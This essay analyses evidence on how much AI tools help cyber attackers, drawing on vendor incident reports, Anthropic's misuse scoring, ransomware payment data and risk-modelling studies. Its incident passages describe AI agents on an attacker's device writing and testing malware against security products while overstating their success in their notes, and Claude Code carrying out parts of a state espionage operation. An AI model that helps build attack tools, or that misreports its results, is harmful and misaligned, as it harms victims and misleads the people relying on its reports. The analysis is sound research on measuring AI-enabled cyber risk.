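The score doesn't subtract what the person could have done without Claude. Suppose a beginner and an established criminal both ask for the same malicious program. The beginner can't get one any other way, while the criminal already rents a better one and only wants a spare. The beginner gains far more from Claude, but the criminal could well score higher because the scale awards points for sophistication.

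The score therefore measures how dangerous someone is and how deeply AI is involved in what they do. It could rise because attackers are achieving more with AI, because capable attackers have moved existing work to Claude, or because newer models can do more. The account with the maximum score of 100 belonged to a state-backed espionage group that had Claude Code carry out much of an operation against government and infrastructure targets. A state could also have hired people to do that work, so we can't tell how large the uplift was, even from the maximum score.

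Guru and colleagues also found that technical skill was a weak predictor of risk. After they removed skill from the risk score, its correlation with the rest of the score was 0.28, so skill accounts for about 8% of the variation. They conclude that the people who get the most uplift are not necessarily the most skilled. But Claude graded each person's skill from their requests and tool use, and an expert who delegates only dull work may look like a beginner. The most skilled users may also have avoided detection. The correlation is a good reason not to assume that only experts can be dangerous with AI, but it doesn't show who gains most from it.

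The data are more useful for learning what attackers want. Most of the accounts sought help with malware, but only 54 used the model to move from one computer to another inside a network. Those 54 had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. Between the two halves of the year, phishing fell by 8.6%, while finding user accounts on a victim's network rose by 8.9%. More people seem to be using AI during a break-in as well as before it.

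Verizon came closest to providing a baseline. It used a public catalogue from MITRE, a US research organisation, to count the known programs that already perform each technique people had used Claude for. The median was 55, and fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved a technique with at most one known program. This supports Collier and Clayton's view that most technical skill was already available cheaply. However, some programs in the catalogue may be private state tools that criminals can't buy. The count also doesn't measure how long it takes to find and adapt an existing program, so it is stronger evidence that AI didn't give attackers new abilities than that it didn't save them time.

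### Breach records and surveys

Verizon suggests that AI may not be raising phishing's success rate against organisations. Phishing was the way in for 16% of the breaches Verizon studied, the same share as the year before, and one might expect that share to grow if AI made phishing much more effective. In Anthropic's data, phishing made up 44% of the methods of getting into a network that people used AI for.

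A constant share is weak evidence for that. If every kind of attack caused 30% more breaches, phishing would still account for 16% of them, but it would have 30% more victims. The breach data also end in November 2025 and leave out fraud against individuals, where the forum research found much of the criminal use of AI.

Surveys are far more alarming. IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026) reports that the share of malicious breaches involving AI rose by 56% in a year to one in four, which implies that it was about 16% before. The study surveyed 602 organisations that had suffered an incident, according to Alston Privacy. AI-enabled breaches cost $6 million on average, about $1 million more than breaches in general, but AI did not necessarily cause the difference, because attackers who go to the trouble of imitating an executive's voice may choose richer targets.

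Sophos found very little AI use by attackers in its own cases. *Fake AI, real malware* reviewed 86 cases from the year to June 2026 that Sophos staff or systems had tagged as involving AI. Only 34 were attacks that involved AI. In 25 of the others, a legitimate developer's AI tool had set off an alarm, and in 27 an AI-related word had appeared by coincidence. Analysts then added four cases from other investigations. In 35 of the resulting 38, the attackers had exploited AI brands or software, mostly by offering fake installers for products such as Claude. Attackers used AI themselves in the other three, though one of those is uncertain.

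The two studies count different things. IBM's figure consists mostly of deepfake impersonation and AI-enabled malware, and a fake voice on the phone leaves no trace on the computers that Sophos monitors. IBM also relied on what victims believed about the attack, whereas Sophos looked for evidence in each case.

But the count of three is also misleading, because all three cases came from the four that analysts had added. The tags had caught many fake installers but no attackers who used AI. Sophos's review is therefore good evidence that much of what people call an AI attack is ordinary malware with an AI label, but not that attackers rarely use AI.

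In another widely quoted figure, the security company CrowdStrike reported an 89% increase in attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries" from 2024 to 2025. CSIS points out that most of these attacks used existing methods. If the figure counts every attack by a group that uses AI, it could also rise without any increase in total attacks. For example, if ten groups each carry out 100 attacks a year and the number of groups using AI rises from two to four, attacks by AI-enabled groups double from 200 to 400 while the total stays at 1,000.

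### What four attackers would have done without AI

There are too few individual cases to give a rate, but we can examine what AI changed in them. IBM's *A Slopoly start to AI-enhanced ransomware attacks* describes how, in early 2026, Hive0163, an established ransomware group responsible for several major attacks, installed a backdoor that a language model had probably written. A backdoor lets an attacker return to a computer and run commands on it. IBM calls this one "mediocre at best", and comments in its code described abilities it didn't have. The group still used it to keep access to a server for more than a week.

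Hive0163 would probably have kept its access without the AI-written backdoor. It had already installed several of its own backdoors and added this one late in the attack, so IBM thinks the group was trying the tool out. The tool probably added almost nothing to this attack's chance of success. AI may still have helped the group with development, by letting it replace a backdoor with less work whenever defenders learned to recognise the old one. IBM writes that AI reduces development to "a fraction of the time", but gives no measurement.

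Huntress' *Analyzing AI-Augmented Network Enumeration* describes the company's investigation of a 3 June 2026 intrusion that relied mainly on stolen passwords. The attacker logged in, ran a script that listed the network's users and computers, and about half an hour later brought in a legitimate copying tool that criminals often use to steal data. Only the script appears to be AI-written. Its title included the words "100% Working" and "FULLY FIXED", and it still contained a placeholder where the user should have entered the name of a real server. It also produced a neatly formatted report, which would be of little use to an attacker.

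The attacker could probably have obtained the same information without AI, since network-mapping software is easy to find and the attacker used a well-known tool of this kind later in the same intrusion. The script's title suggests several rounds of errors and repairs, so writing it may have taken longer than downloading a ready-made tool. Its advantage was that no antivirus product had a signature for it. But the script was noisy, and Huntress reconstructed all of it from the system's logs. Huntress concluded that AI "isn't changing the game" here.

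APT28, a Russian state group also known as Fancy Bear, deployed malware that uses an online language model to write commands for exploring the infected computer and stealing data. According to MITRE's *LAMEHUG* (2026), Ukraine's computer emergency response team identified the malware in July 2025 in phishing emails to government officials. The group had written its requests to the model in advance, so it could presumably have written the commands in advance too. CrowdStrike's analysts, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-powered Cyber-Attacks Up Significantly in the Last Year, Warns CrowdStrike*, saw no meaningful increase in effectiveness or sophistication over traditional malware.

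AI may have made APT28's program harder to recognise, because the commands can differ between victims. But the program also has to contact an AI service, and Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) describes that traffic as one of the few reliable ways to detect it. For a group that already had working malware, the net effect could have been slightly positive or slightly negative.

An attack on internet firewalls in early 2026 is harder to dismiss. *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), from Amazon's cloud computing business AWS, describes a Russian-speaking person or small group who got into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February. AWS rates the attacker's own technical ability as low to medium. The attacker used at least two commercial AI services to plan attacks and write tools. The attacker didn't need a software flaw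 in the firewalls, because their owners had left the management pages open to the internet with weak passwords and no two-factor authentication.

The count of 600 firewalls doesn't measure uplift, because it works out to about 15 a day and scripts that try common passwords on large numbers of machines are much older than language models. Some of the firewalls also appear to have belonged to the same organisation. AI probably made more of a difference afterwards, when the attacker had to sort through the stolen settings and decide what to do inside each network. The attacker once gave a model the full layout of a victim's network and asked for a plan. This kind of work grows with the number of victims, and Herley considered it the main limit on individual attacks.

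AWS believes an operation of this scale would once have required a much larger and more skilled team. Its main evidence is the amount and variety of custom software on the attacker's server. But an unskilled attacker without AI might have rented software instead, and AWS does not compare the operation with that. AWS says the attacker took over the internal networks of "multiple" organisations but gives no number, and it reports no completed ransomware attack.

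The attacker's tools failed in unusual situations. In their notes, the attacker recorded repeatedly failing against machines with up-to-date software and moving on to easier targets after these failures. The attacker had hundreds of other firewalls to choose from, so they lost very little by giving up on a difficult victim. This is the best real example of how a flawed tool could be useful to someone who cares about the number of victims, although the size of the gain is unknown.

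### Why AI use is hard to see

Investigators can see what an attacker did on a victim's computer, but they usually can't examine the attacker's own computer, where a chatbot may have helped to choose the target, translate an email or fix a script. Sophos says AI assistance is often "invisible in telemetry" and thinks AI-assisted attacks are probably more common than any security company can prove.

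Much of the evidence comes from attackers' mistakes. AWS could describe the firewall attacks in detail because the attacker had left plans, victims' data and source code on an open server. CSIS cites leaked internal chats in which members of the ransomware group Black Basta routinely discussed using ChatGPT to draft phishing messages. Without the leak, investigators would have had only the emails, and a competent email looks the same whether a chatbot or a person wrote it.

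In May 2026, Sophos found about a dozen AI agents writing malware and testing it against security products on an unauthorised device inside a customer's network. They had produced nearly 80 modules, and Sophos estimates that the process took days instead of weeks. The same operator later stole data and deployed ransomware. If the attacker had kept the device somewhere else, investigators would have found only the finished malware, which showed no sign of containing AI. The main agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, so the case is more informative about strong tools than about weak ones. Even so, the agents overstated their results, recording near-universal success against the security products in their notes, which the evidence did not fully support.

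Some of the work that limits a criminal business happens after the break-in, when security products can no longer record it. In a ransomware case involving the group DragonForce, the attackers pressed the victim to pay by using a detailed analysis of the stolen files, which covered personal data and legal risks. Sophos strongly suspects that AI wrote the analysis. Investigators learned of it only because it came up in the negotiations, and they would have no way of knowing whether other gangs produce similar analyses and keep them private.

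The clues investigators rely on are also easy to remove. An attacker can delete the comments from a script, and compiling a program normally removes them anyway. IBM expects AI-written malware to become harder to spot for this reason. The known cases therefore overrepresent scripts and careless attackers.

Investigators can also mistake human work for AI output. The uncertain case in Sophos's review was a ransomware attack in which one script had comments explaining each step and the attacker tested file access unusually thoroughly. The ransomware then encrypted its own ransom note, so the victim couldn't read the demand. Sophos considers this evidence of AI use circumstantial, since people write bad software too. If AI did write the program, the error may have kept the attacker from collecting the ransom.

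Nobody knows what share of attackers' AI use investigators recognise, so a count of known cases cannot show how common it is. Sophos's three cases would imply a total of 30 if investigators noticed AI one time in ten, and 300 if they noticed it one time in a hundred.

### Who publishes the evidence

Almost all of this evidence comes from companies that sell security products or AI models. Unit 42, Arctic Wolf and Huntress all conclude that AI-made malware is a real danger and that products like theirs can detect it, and both conclusions help them sell those products. Arctic Wolf's 39% is a failure rate for signature-based antivirus, and the company recommends its own machine-learning product in the same report. Anthropic benefits from showing that its models are powerful and that it catches people who misuse them.

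This affects which figures reach the headlines, though it doesn't make them false. A company is more likely to put "one in four breaches" in a press release than the number of people it asked. Findings that make a company's product seem less necessary, like Larson's scepticism, deserve more trust, and so do reports that explain how the company chose its cases. Sophos rejected 52 of its 86 tagged cases and published the reasons. Unit 42 said that about 97% of its collection had never reached a customer, although it could have led with the figure of 405.

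None of these reports follows one group's output before and after it adopted AI. The most useful evidence would be a gang's own records of its staff numbers, the hours they worked and the victims they attacked each month. Members of ransomware groups discuss AI in leaked chats, and a larger leak could make a before-and-after comparison possible.

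## From gain per attack to total harm

An AI tool can help every attacker who uses it and still do the public little extra harm, for example if the additional attacks hit companies that other criminals have already robbed. It can also do more damage than the time it saves would suggest if the attacks reach defenders who are already overworked. Without a gang's own records from before and after it adopted AI, researchers can only estimate how a small gain might affect total harm, then compare the result with totals such as the number of ransomware victims.

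### A worked illustration

All the numbers here are invented. Suppose AI doubles the speed of stages that take up 30% of an attacker's labour. Those stages now take half as long and the other 70% of the work takes as long as before, so the number of attacks the attacker can make rises by

**1 ÷ (0.70 + 0.15) − 1 ≈ 18%**

If AI did those stages instantly, the gain would be only 43%, because the rest of the work would remain. A mediocre tool that doubles the speed of those stages therefore provides about two-fifths of that gain.

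A company that faces 50 independent attempts a year, each with a 1% chance of success, avoids a breach only if every attempt fails. The probability of that is 0.99⁵⁰, or 60.5%, so the chance of a breach is 39.5%. If all the attackers adopt the tool, the company faces about 59 attempts. If the tool also raises each attempt's chance of success to 1.2%, the chance of a breach is 1 − 0.988⁵⁹, or about 51%.

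| Attempts a year | Chance of success for each | Chance of at least one breach | Average number of breaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.0% | 39.5% | 0.50 |
| 59 | 1.0% | 44.7% | 0.59 |
| 50 | 1.2% | 45.3% | 0.60 |
| 59 | 1.2% | 50.9% | 0.71 |
| 59 | 0.8% | 37.7% | 0.47 |

Over 50 attempts, the rise from 1% to 1.2% adds almost 6 percentage points to the company's risk. A trial would need about 43,000 attempts in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise that small. In the last row, the tool's errors hurt the attackers more than its speed helps them.

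The extra attempts also take up defenders' time. In a simple queue model, a response team handles incidents one at a time, and the average number waiting or in progress is *b* ÷ (1 − *b*), where *b* is the share of time the team is busy. A team that is busy 70% of the time has 2.3 open incidents on average. With 18% more work, it is busy 82% of the time and the average doubles to 4.7.

| Busy before | Busy after | Open incidents before | Open incidents after |
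|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 35% | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 59% | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| 70% | 82% | 2.3 | 4.7 |
| 80% | 94% | 4.0 | 16 |
| 85% | 100% | 5.7 | Grows without limit |

For the team that starts at 70%, the average incident also stays open 70% longer. If each incident takes four hours of work, the average time to close it rises from 13 hours to 23, which gives an intruder about 10 more hours inside the network. The same increase in workload would cause little delay for a team with plenty of spare time.

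The queue model assumes that incidents arrive at random, that the work they need varies a lot, and that all of the team's work comes from attackers who use the tool. If only half of the work comes from them, the average number of open incidents rises to 3.2 instead of 4.7. Real teams also handle urgent cases first and can bring in outside help. The calculation is a reason to worry about thinly staffed defenders, but it can't be used to forecast any particular team's backlog.

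### When the slow stage is somewhere else

The 18% gain depends on the attacker being able to move the saved time to the slowest stage. Falling prices for network access suggest that breaking in is no longer the slowest stage for many ransomware gangs. They often buy access to company networks from initial access brokers, criminals who break in and sell that access. The average price fell from about $1,400 in 2023 to $439 in 2026, according to figures from the security company Darkweb IQ in the annual report of Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments (covered in The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*). Darkweb IQ describes an "oversupply of cheap but operationally constrained inventory", meaning that brokers have plenty of access to sell but buyers find much of it hard to use.

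Brokers received about $14 million in 2025, while ransomware gangs took in about $820 million. Even if the gangs were the brokers' only customers, they spent less than 2% of their income on bought access. A tool that made ordinary break-ins even cheaper would therefore save them very little. Access with high privileges still sells at a premium, according to Chainalysis' *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate*, so a tool that turned low-privilege access into high-privilege access could matter more. Darkweb IQ lists AI-assisted tools, automation and the spread of stolen passwords among the causes of the glut of access, but does not estimate how much each contributed.

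Gangs can also get past a slow stage by dropping it. Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) draws on leaked chats from a gang that has largely stopped encrypting its victims' files. The gang instead steals the files and threatens to publish them, which saves it the work of deploying ransomware. Coveware, which helps victims respond to extortion, does not credit AI with this change, and the change may well have saved the gang more time than a chatbot would. The gang still phones lawyers while posing as IT support and sometimes walks into their offices. AI can help it research a lawyer, but a person still has to make the office visits.

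Negotiation is another possible limit. Only about a fifth of Coveware's clients pay, so a gang does most of its bargaining with victims who won't pay. Chainalysis notes that researchers saw gangs experimenting with AI negotiators in mid-2025, but it doesn't say whether the experiments brought in more money.

### Attempts that fail together

The 51% in the illustration also assumes that attempts are independent. In reality, attempts on the same company may all fail or almost all succeed, depending on its defences. Suppose that one company in ten has a weakness that gives each attempt a 10% chance, and the other nine are safe. The average chance is still 1%, but after 50 attempts on each company, attackers have breached only 9.9% of them. If the tool raises this to 59 attempts and a 12% chance against the weak companies, the share rises to 10.0%. The tool adds almost nothing in this example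 because attackers had already breached nearly every weak company without it.

The result changes if attackers have mostly left the weak companies alone. With five attempts a year on each company, the same tool raises the share of companies breached from 4.1% to about 5.3%. Murphy and Stone's argument about neglected targets therefore depends on how often attackers target weak organisations now. If they already face constant attempts, 18% more will make little difference.

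AI may make attempts more alike, as it did in Yu and colleagues' trial. If this similarity gives a company a one-in-five chance of blocking every attempt in a year, its risk in the original illustration falls from 51% to 41%, close to its level without AI. A shared mistake can hurt attackers just as much after they get in. Chainalysis mentions VolkLocker, a type of ransomware with a cryptographic flaw that let some victims recover their files without paying.

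Attackers also compete for the same victims. In the illustration, the average number of breaches per company rises by 42%, but the share of companies breached at least once rises by only 29%. Nearly half of the extra breaches hit a company that someone else has already breached that year. Those repeat breaches may earn very little. According to Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026), criminals often steal the same customer data more than once in a year, and companies that have already been extorted once see less point in paying again. In June 2026, after the software company Klue reportedly paid one gang to delete stolen data, a second gang was found to have samples of it.

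Repeated large-scale extortion can make victims less willing to pay. The gang Cl0p has five times bought or found a flaw in widely used business software and used it to steal data from as many organisations as possible. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) estimates that close to 25% of more than 100 victims paid in the first campaign, in 2021, which probably earned the gang tens of millions of dollars. By the fifth, in late 2025, Cl0p could still reach a very large number of organisations at once, but Coveware considered the tactic less effective at making them pay.

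### Nine models of risk

Murray and colleagues tried to replace invented numbers like these with estimates. Their December 2025 report models nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by a leading state. Two of the scenarios involve the same kind of ransomware gang, which attacks a small company in one and a large company in the other. The report compares them to see whether AI would let the gang take on better-defended victims.

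For each scenario, they first estimated the yearly damage if AI gave attackers no real help. They used records from police forces, government agencies and security companies, mostly from the previous two or three years, and had an expert review each model. They then broke the attack into steps and assumed that it succeeds only if every step does, so small improvements compound. An attack with five steps that each work 80% of the time succeeds in 33% of cases. Raising each step to 82% brings the total to 37%, a relative gain of 13%.

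To connect the models to something measurable, Murray and colleagues used Cybench and a second benchmark, BountyBench, which consists of 40 real software flaws, and ranked the tasks in each by difficulty. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated how the factors in one scenario would change if attackers had an AI that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty. They gave a range for each answer, discussed their disagreements and then estimated again. To get more estimates, the researchers also asked language models to answer as experts would, and a human expert checked those answers for implausible values. A computer simulation then repeatedly drew random values from the ranges to produce a range for the total damage.

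In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI systems of the time increased the expected damage. An AI that could reliably solve every task in the benchmarks would increase it significantly more. Neither low-skilled nor high-skilled attackers consistently gained more. All four factors in the formula for total harm contributed to the increase.

The study's design makes the count of seven less impressive. The researchers left out scenarios in which they expected AI to make a negligible difference. They also assumed that every attacker makes full use of AI and that safeguards stop nobody. Those assumptions suit a study of how bad things could get, but they push the estimates above what one would expect from partial adoption of mediocre tools. It is more surprising that two scenarios still showed no increase.

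The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attempts, than about probabilities, and their estimates diverged further as the AI became more capable. This makes it particularly hard to estimate the gains of established attackers, which should come mainly from making more attempts. The language models' estimates of quantities were lower and less uncertain than the human experts' estimates, and there is no way to tell which group was closer to the truth. Neither benchmark tests social engineering (tricking people), so any estimate for those steps is extrapolated from hacking puzzles.

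Errors multiply along with the gains. If each of the four factors rises by 10%, total harm rises by 46%. If the true rise in each could be anything from zero to 20%, the rise in total harm could be anything from zero to 107%. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers, and publish them mainly so that other experts can say where they disagree.

### Google DeepMind's search for bottlenecks

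Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind analysed more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, which Google's threat intelligence team had recorded from over 20 countries, and chose seven typical attack chains. They then looked for stages that AI might suddenly make much easier, considering the time, effort and knowledge each stage needs and how hard it is to repeat at scale.

Rodriguez and colleagues propose tracking the cost of a basket of attacks, much as statisticians measure inflation by tracking the price of a basket of goods. In the illustration above, doubling the speed of 30% of the work would lower the cost of that attack by 15%, assuming labour is the only cost. An index like this would show that even a very large improvement in a minor stage hardly affects the total cost.

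They also wrote 50 new hacking challenges and gave them to an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash. The model solved 8 of the 10 easiest challenges, 4 of 28 of medium difficulty and none of the 12 hard ones. They judged it unable to carry out a whole attack or to help significantly with a high-impact one, but still concluded that AI was giving attackers "greater speed, scale, and throughput", without disruptive change. That model is far behind the leading systems of late 2026, so the result fairly describes what a weak tool might offer. But the study didn't measure how much time attackers saved. The 12,000 cases show what people asked AI to do, and count failed attempts the same as successful ones.

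Rodriguez and colleagues use "bottleneck" in a different sense, to mean a stage where attackers face serious hurdles and defenders have a good chance of stopping them. Answering 1,000 emails from fraud victims presents no serious hurdle, but it may limit how many people a fraudster can rob. Their framework focuses on technical stages, such as avoiding detection and keeping access to a network, where they think others have underestimated AI. They also relied on the activity of state-linked groups to select attack chains, and those groups are slowed down at different stages from a fraud business.

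### Why a capable model is not yet a risk

A more basic objection is that tests of what a model can do are weak evidence of harm. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, point out that risk assessments in other fields identify a hazard, estimate how often it will occur and estimate its consequences. A hacking benchmark identifies a hazard and helps estimate its frequency, because attackers are more likely to use a model that works. It doesn't measure whether attackers have a reason to adopt the model or how much damage they would do with it.

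By one account, criminals are likely to adopt a tool if it cuts the cost of an existing operation, lets them reach many victims at once, requires little expertise or helps them get past defences. AI-written phishing emails seem to meet all these conditions. Yet the FBI's complaint centre saw no notable increase in reported phishing in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body, recorded a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden drop, which it attributed to the closure of Freenom, a service that had given away internet domain names.

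If phishing fell when free domains disappeared, the number of attacks probably depended more on having cheap places to host fake websites than on the time it took to write emails. Freenom's closure also disrupted many unrelated campaigns at once, however well their senders wrote. Lukošiūtė and Swanda conclude that much of the research on AI-written phishing may have focused on a step that wasn't limiting criminals.

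The evidence is suggestive but old and incomplete. We don't know whether phishing would have fallen further without language models. Reports to the FBI cover only the frauds that victims notice and report. Lukošiūtė and Swanda acknowledge that attackers may simply have been slow to adopt AI, and their remark that few use it for phishing no longer fits the behaviour of groups such as TA4903.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda support their scepticism with a precedent. Since 2013, researchers have written thousands of papers on images altered so that AI systems misread them, but the pair found a striking lack of documented cases of criminals using the papers' mathematical methods to do harm. People who wanted to fool a camera tended to do something simple, like wearing a mask. The comparison works well for elaborate attacks, but less well for mediocre AI tools, which appeal to criminals because they are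 simple.

Their own case study tested leading models as ordinary assistants that answer an attacker's technical questions. The models usually complied and were moderately accurate, but the researchers rated the risk as only moderate because the answers gave attackers a limited advantage. The case study is one of the few assessments to focus on a middling tool. Its rating depends on judgement about adoption and impact, so it is as open to dispute as the estimates of Murray and colleagues. Those estimates, which Swanda also later worked on, can be read as an attempt to supply the parts of a risk assessment that benchmarks leave out.

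### More victims, but not more money

Ransomware offers a rough check on whether more attacks lead to more harm. Gangs name their victims on leak sites and take payment in cryptocurrency, which leaves a public record. In 2025 the number of claimed attacks rose by 50%, according to The Record, while the payments that Chainalysis could trace fell from $892 million to about $820 million. Traced income per claimed attack therefore fell by about 39%, and only 28% of victims paid.

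Total payments may not have fallen. Chainalysis keeps finding more payments after each year ends, and it expects the 2025 figure to reach about $900 million. Its first estimate for 2024 was $813 million, and its first estimate for 2025 was 1% higher. Even by these first estimates, gangs earned about a third less per claimed attack in 2025.

The count of claimed attacks is imperfect too. Gangs use leak sites mainly to put pressure on victims who have not paid, so a fall in the share who pay can lengthen the list without any increase in attacks. Veeam's *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* (2026), from the company that owns Coveware, shows the share of clients who paid falling from 25% in the last quarter of 2024 to 20% a year later. If gangs attacked 1,000 companies and listed everyone who refused, that change alone would lengthen the list from 750 names to 800. That 7% increase is much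 too small to explain a rise of 50%. Some gangs also repost old victims or copy names from rivals, and nobody knows how much that adds.

Three companies reported record ransomware counts for the third quarter of 2026, although the highest count was 8% above the lowest. The security company Check Point found 2,830 listed victims (Pogorelec, 2026, *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay*), and its competitor GuidePoint counted 2,760 (Hinton, 2026, *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds*). The research firm Comparitech counted 2,627 claimed attacks (Coker, 2026, *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks*).

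Payments in the same quarter are much harder to interpret. The next table combines Coveware's recent figures with figures from a year earlier, taken from SecurityWeek's *Ransomware Payments Dropped in Q3 2025*. The last row shows the share of clients who paid multiplied by the average payment.

| Coveware's cases | Q3 2025 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share who paid | 23% | 19% | Just over 20% |
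| Average payment | $377,000 | $1,881,000 | $1,025,000 |
| Median payment | $140,000 | $150,000 | $400,000 |
| Average income per case | $87,000 | $357,000 | About $210,000 |

On these figures, gangs' income per case more than doubled in a year. But Coveware attributes the jump in the second quarter of 2026 to a few very large payments, many of them from law firms that the Silent Ransom Group had robbed. Among GuidePoint's clients, gangs' income per case fell by about 45% in a year, because the share of clients who paid fell from 50% to just under 21% while the average payment rose from $240,000 to $321,000. That result rests on only 29 cases, of which about six ended in payment. Veeam also warns that Coveware's cases are not a representative sample of the market. We therefore can't tell from the quarterly figures whether criminals are earning more in 2026.

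A longer official series shows that income only loosely follows the number of attacks. FinCEN (2025), the US Treasury's financial crime agency, counted 1,512 ransomware incidents in 2023 in reports from banks and other financial firms, about a quarter more than in 2022. Payments rose by 77% to roughly $1.1 billion. In 2025, by contrast, income barely grew while claimed attacks rose by half.

Attackers can still profit from many low-cost attacks. Coveware's *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (2025) describes how the gang Akira used a software flaw to attack record numbers of mid-sized companies in the summer of 2025. Akira generally demanded less than gangs that pursue large companies, but a higher share of its victims paid.

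### Damage that ransom payments miss

A company that refuses to pay a ransom still has to rebuild its systems and absorb lost sales. The Record puts the damage from the 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover at more than $2.5 billion, three times the ransom payments Chainalysis traced worldwide that year. This exceptional case shows that damage can far exceed criminal income, but not that damage usually rises with the number of attacks.

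Survey figures give a better idea of the typical victim. Sophos' *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), based on 2,158 organisations that had suffered an attack, puts the average cost of recovery at $1.7 million, 11% more than a year earlier. The survey doesn't measure the number of victims, but if that number rose by a tenth, total recovery costs would have risen by more than a fifth, whatever happened to ransoms. In the same survey, 48% of organisations whose data was encrypted paid the ransom. Coveware's much lower share includes victims of theft alone, who have less reason to pay because they can still use their files.

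Ransomware probably did more damage in 2025 while earning criminals about the same. More attacks can therefore raise the threat without making attackers richer. Lower income per attack may eventually drive some of them out, but the record counts of late 2026 suggest it hadn't yet.

None of this shows that AI caused the increase. Check Point's analyst, quoted by Pogorelec, attributes the record to steady activity from established gangs and a wider pool of new names. The number of active groups rose from 91 to 117 in one quarter, and 42 of them had never claimed a victim before. These new names may not be new people, so they don't show that AI is bringing in new attackers. Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware Q1 2026* (2026) describes a recurring pattern in which police break up a gang and its members move to others. One of the new names in the third quarter, DeadLock, seems to have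 published a batch of old cases at once.

AI could also be affecting these totals without anyone being able to detect it. If half of all gangs adopted the tool in the illustration and every extra attempt went ahead, the number of attacks would rise by about 9%. Check Point's monthly victim count fell 21%, from 1,042 in August 2026 to 824 in September, with no change in the available technology that would explain it.

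## Which baseline to compare with as tools improve

By late 2026 many criminals who try a new AI tool have already used an older one. They may also be able to pay a specialist or do the job by hand. The gain from the new tool depends on which of these it replaces, so two researchers who agree on every measurement of the tool can still disagree about whether it matters if they compare it with different alternatives.

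### One tool, three baselines

In this invented example, an established attacker values their time at $30 an hour and has a monthly budget of $3,000 for time and expenses together. An attack takes 10 hours by hand, or 8.2 hours with last year's free AI model. The attacker can pay a specialist who doesn't use AI $40 to do part of the work, which leaves 7 hours. A new, mediocre AI tool, also free, cuts the time to 8 hours.

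| Way of working | Cost per attack | Attacks a month | Gain from switching to the new tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | $300 | 10 | 25% |
| Last year's AI model | $246 | 12.2 | 2.5% |
| Specialist without AI | $250 | 12 | 4% |
| New AI tool | $240 | 12.5 | – |

The new tool looks important compared with no AI, but almost worthless compared with last year's model or a specialist. This attacker would otherwise use last year's model, the cheapest alternative, so the new tool's marginal uplift for them is 2.5%. A newcomer who can't get the older model to work, and whom no specialist will deal with, gains the full 25%, so the right baseline depends on the person as well as the tool.

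The comparison with no AI is still useful for deciding how much to spend on defence. A government making that decision needs the 25% figure because it faces attackers who use everything available to them, while the 2.5% figure is the one a company needs when deciding whether to release one more model.

Comparing AI with bought services has become harder because the sellers can use AI too. If AI lets the specialist in the example cut the fee from $40 to $10, an attack costs $220 and the attacker can afford 13.6 a month. The new AI tool is now worse than the specialist, so the attacker has no reason to use it. A study of the tool would show no uplift, even though AI has raised the number of attacks from 12 to 13.6 a month. Hutchins argues that bought services beat home-made AI, but those services may themselves rely partly on AI.

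Attackers' options were also improving before language models. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* recalls that in 1998 members of the hacker group L0pht told the US Senate that they could take down the internet in 30 minutes. That took skill at the time, but the spread of ready-made tools later increased the number of potential attackers. Some of the growth in attacks since 2022 would probably have happened without AI, so a simple before-and-after comparison overstates AI's effect.

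### The argument for strict comparison

The best-known argument for comparing AI with all the alternatives comes from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They were concerned with open-weight models, which critics had accused of helping people do many kinds of harm. Kapoor and colleagues replied that this doesn't show how much risk the models add, since a search engine or a closed model might help just as much. They propose six steps for any claim of this kind:

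1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and how.
2. Estimate the risk that already exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence of additional risk.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against that additional risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They applied these steps to earlier research and found that most of it didn't contain enough evidence to show how much risk open models added.

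Criminals already send fake invoices, and a company that phones its suppliers before changing any bank details will catch most of them no matter who wrote the text. The risk added by a mediocre chatbot that writes fake invoices is therefore the extra invoices that reach companies without such a check. The number of these is much smaller than the number of fake invoices the chatbot can write, and it is more useful to know.

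Strict comparison also helps prevent pointless restrictions. Withholding a tool hurts its legitimate users, and it prevents no harm if attackers can switch to something equally good. But the framework only works if someone can measure the additional risk. This is difficult for established attackers, because the gain from each new tool may be too small for any realistic study to detect.

### How small steps add up

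Suppose that ten AI tools come out one after another, and each lets an attacker make 5% more attacks than the one before. Every tool looks negligible next to its predecessor. Together they raise the number of attacks by

**1.05¹⁰ − 1 ≈ 63%**

| Gain from each tool | After 5 tools | After 10 tools | After 20 tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | 22% | 49% |
| 5% | 28% | 63% | 165% |
| 10% | 61% | 159% | 573% |

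Any single step would be hard to detect in a controlled trial. If people's hourly output has a standard deviation of 40% of the average, a trial needs about 1,000 people per group to detect a 5% gain with 80% power, but fewer than ten per group to detect a 63% gain. Ten well-run trials of ordinary size, each comparing a new tool with the previous one, could easily all show no significant effect, while one small trial comparing the tenth tool with no AI would probably show a large one.

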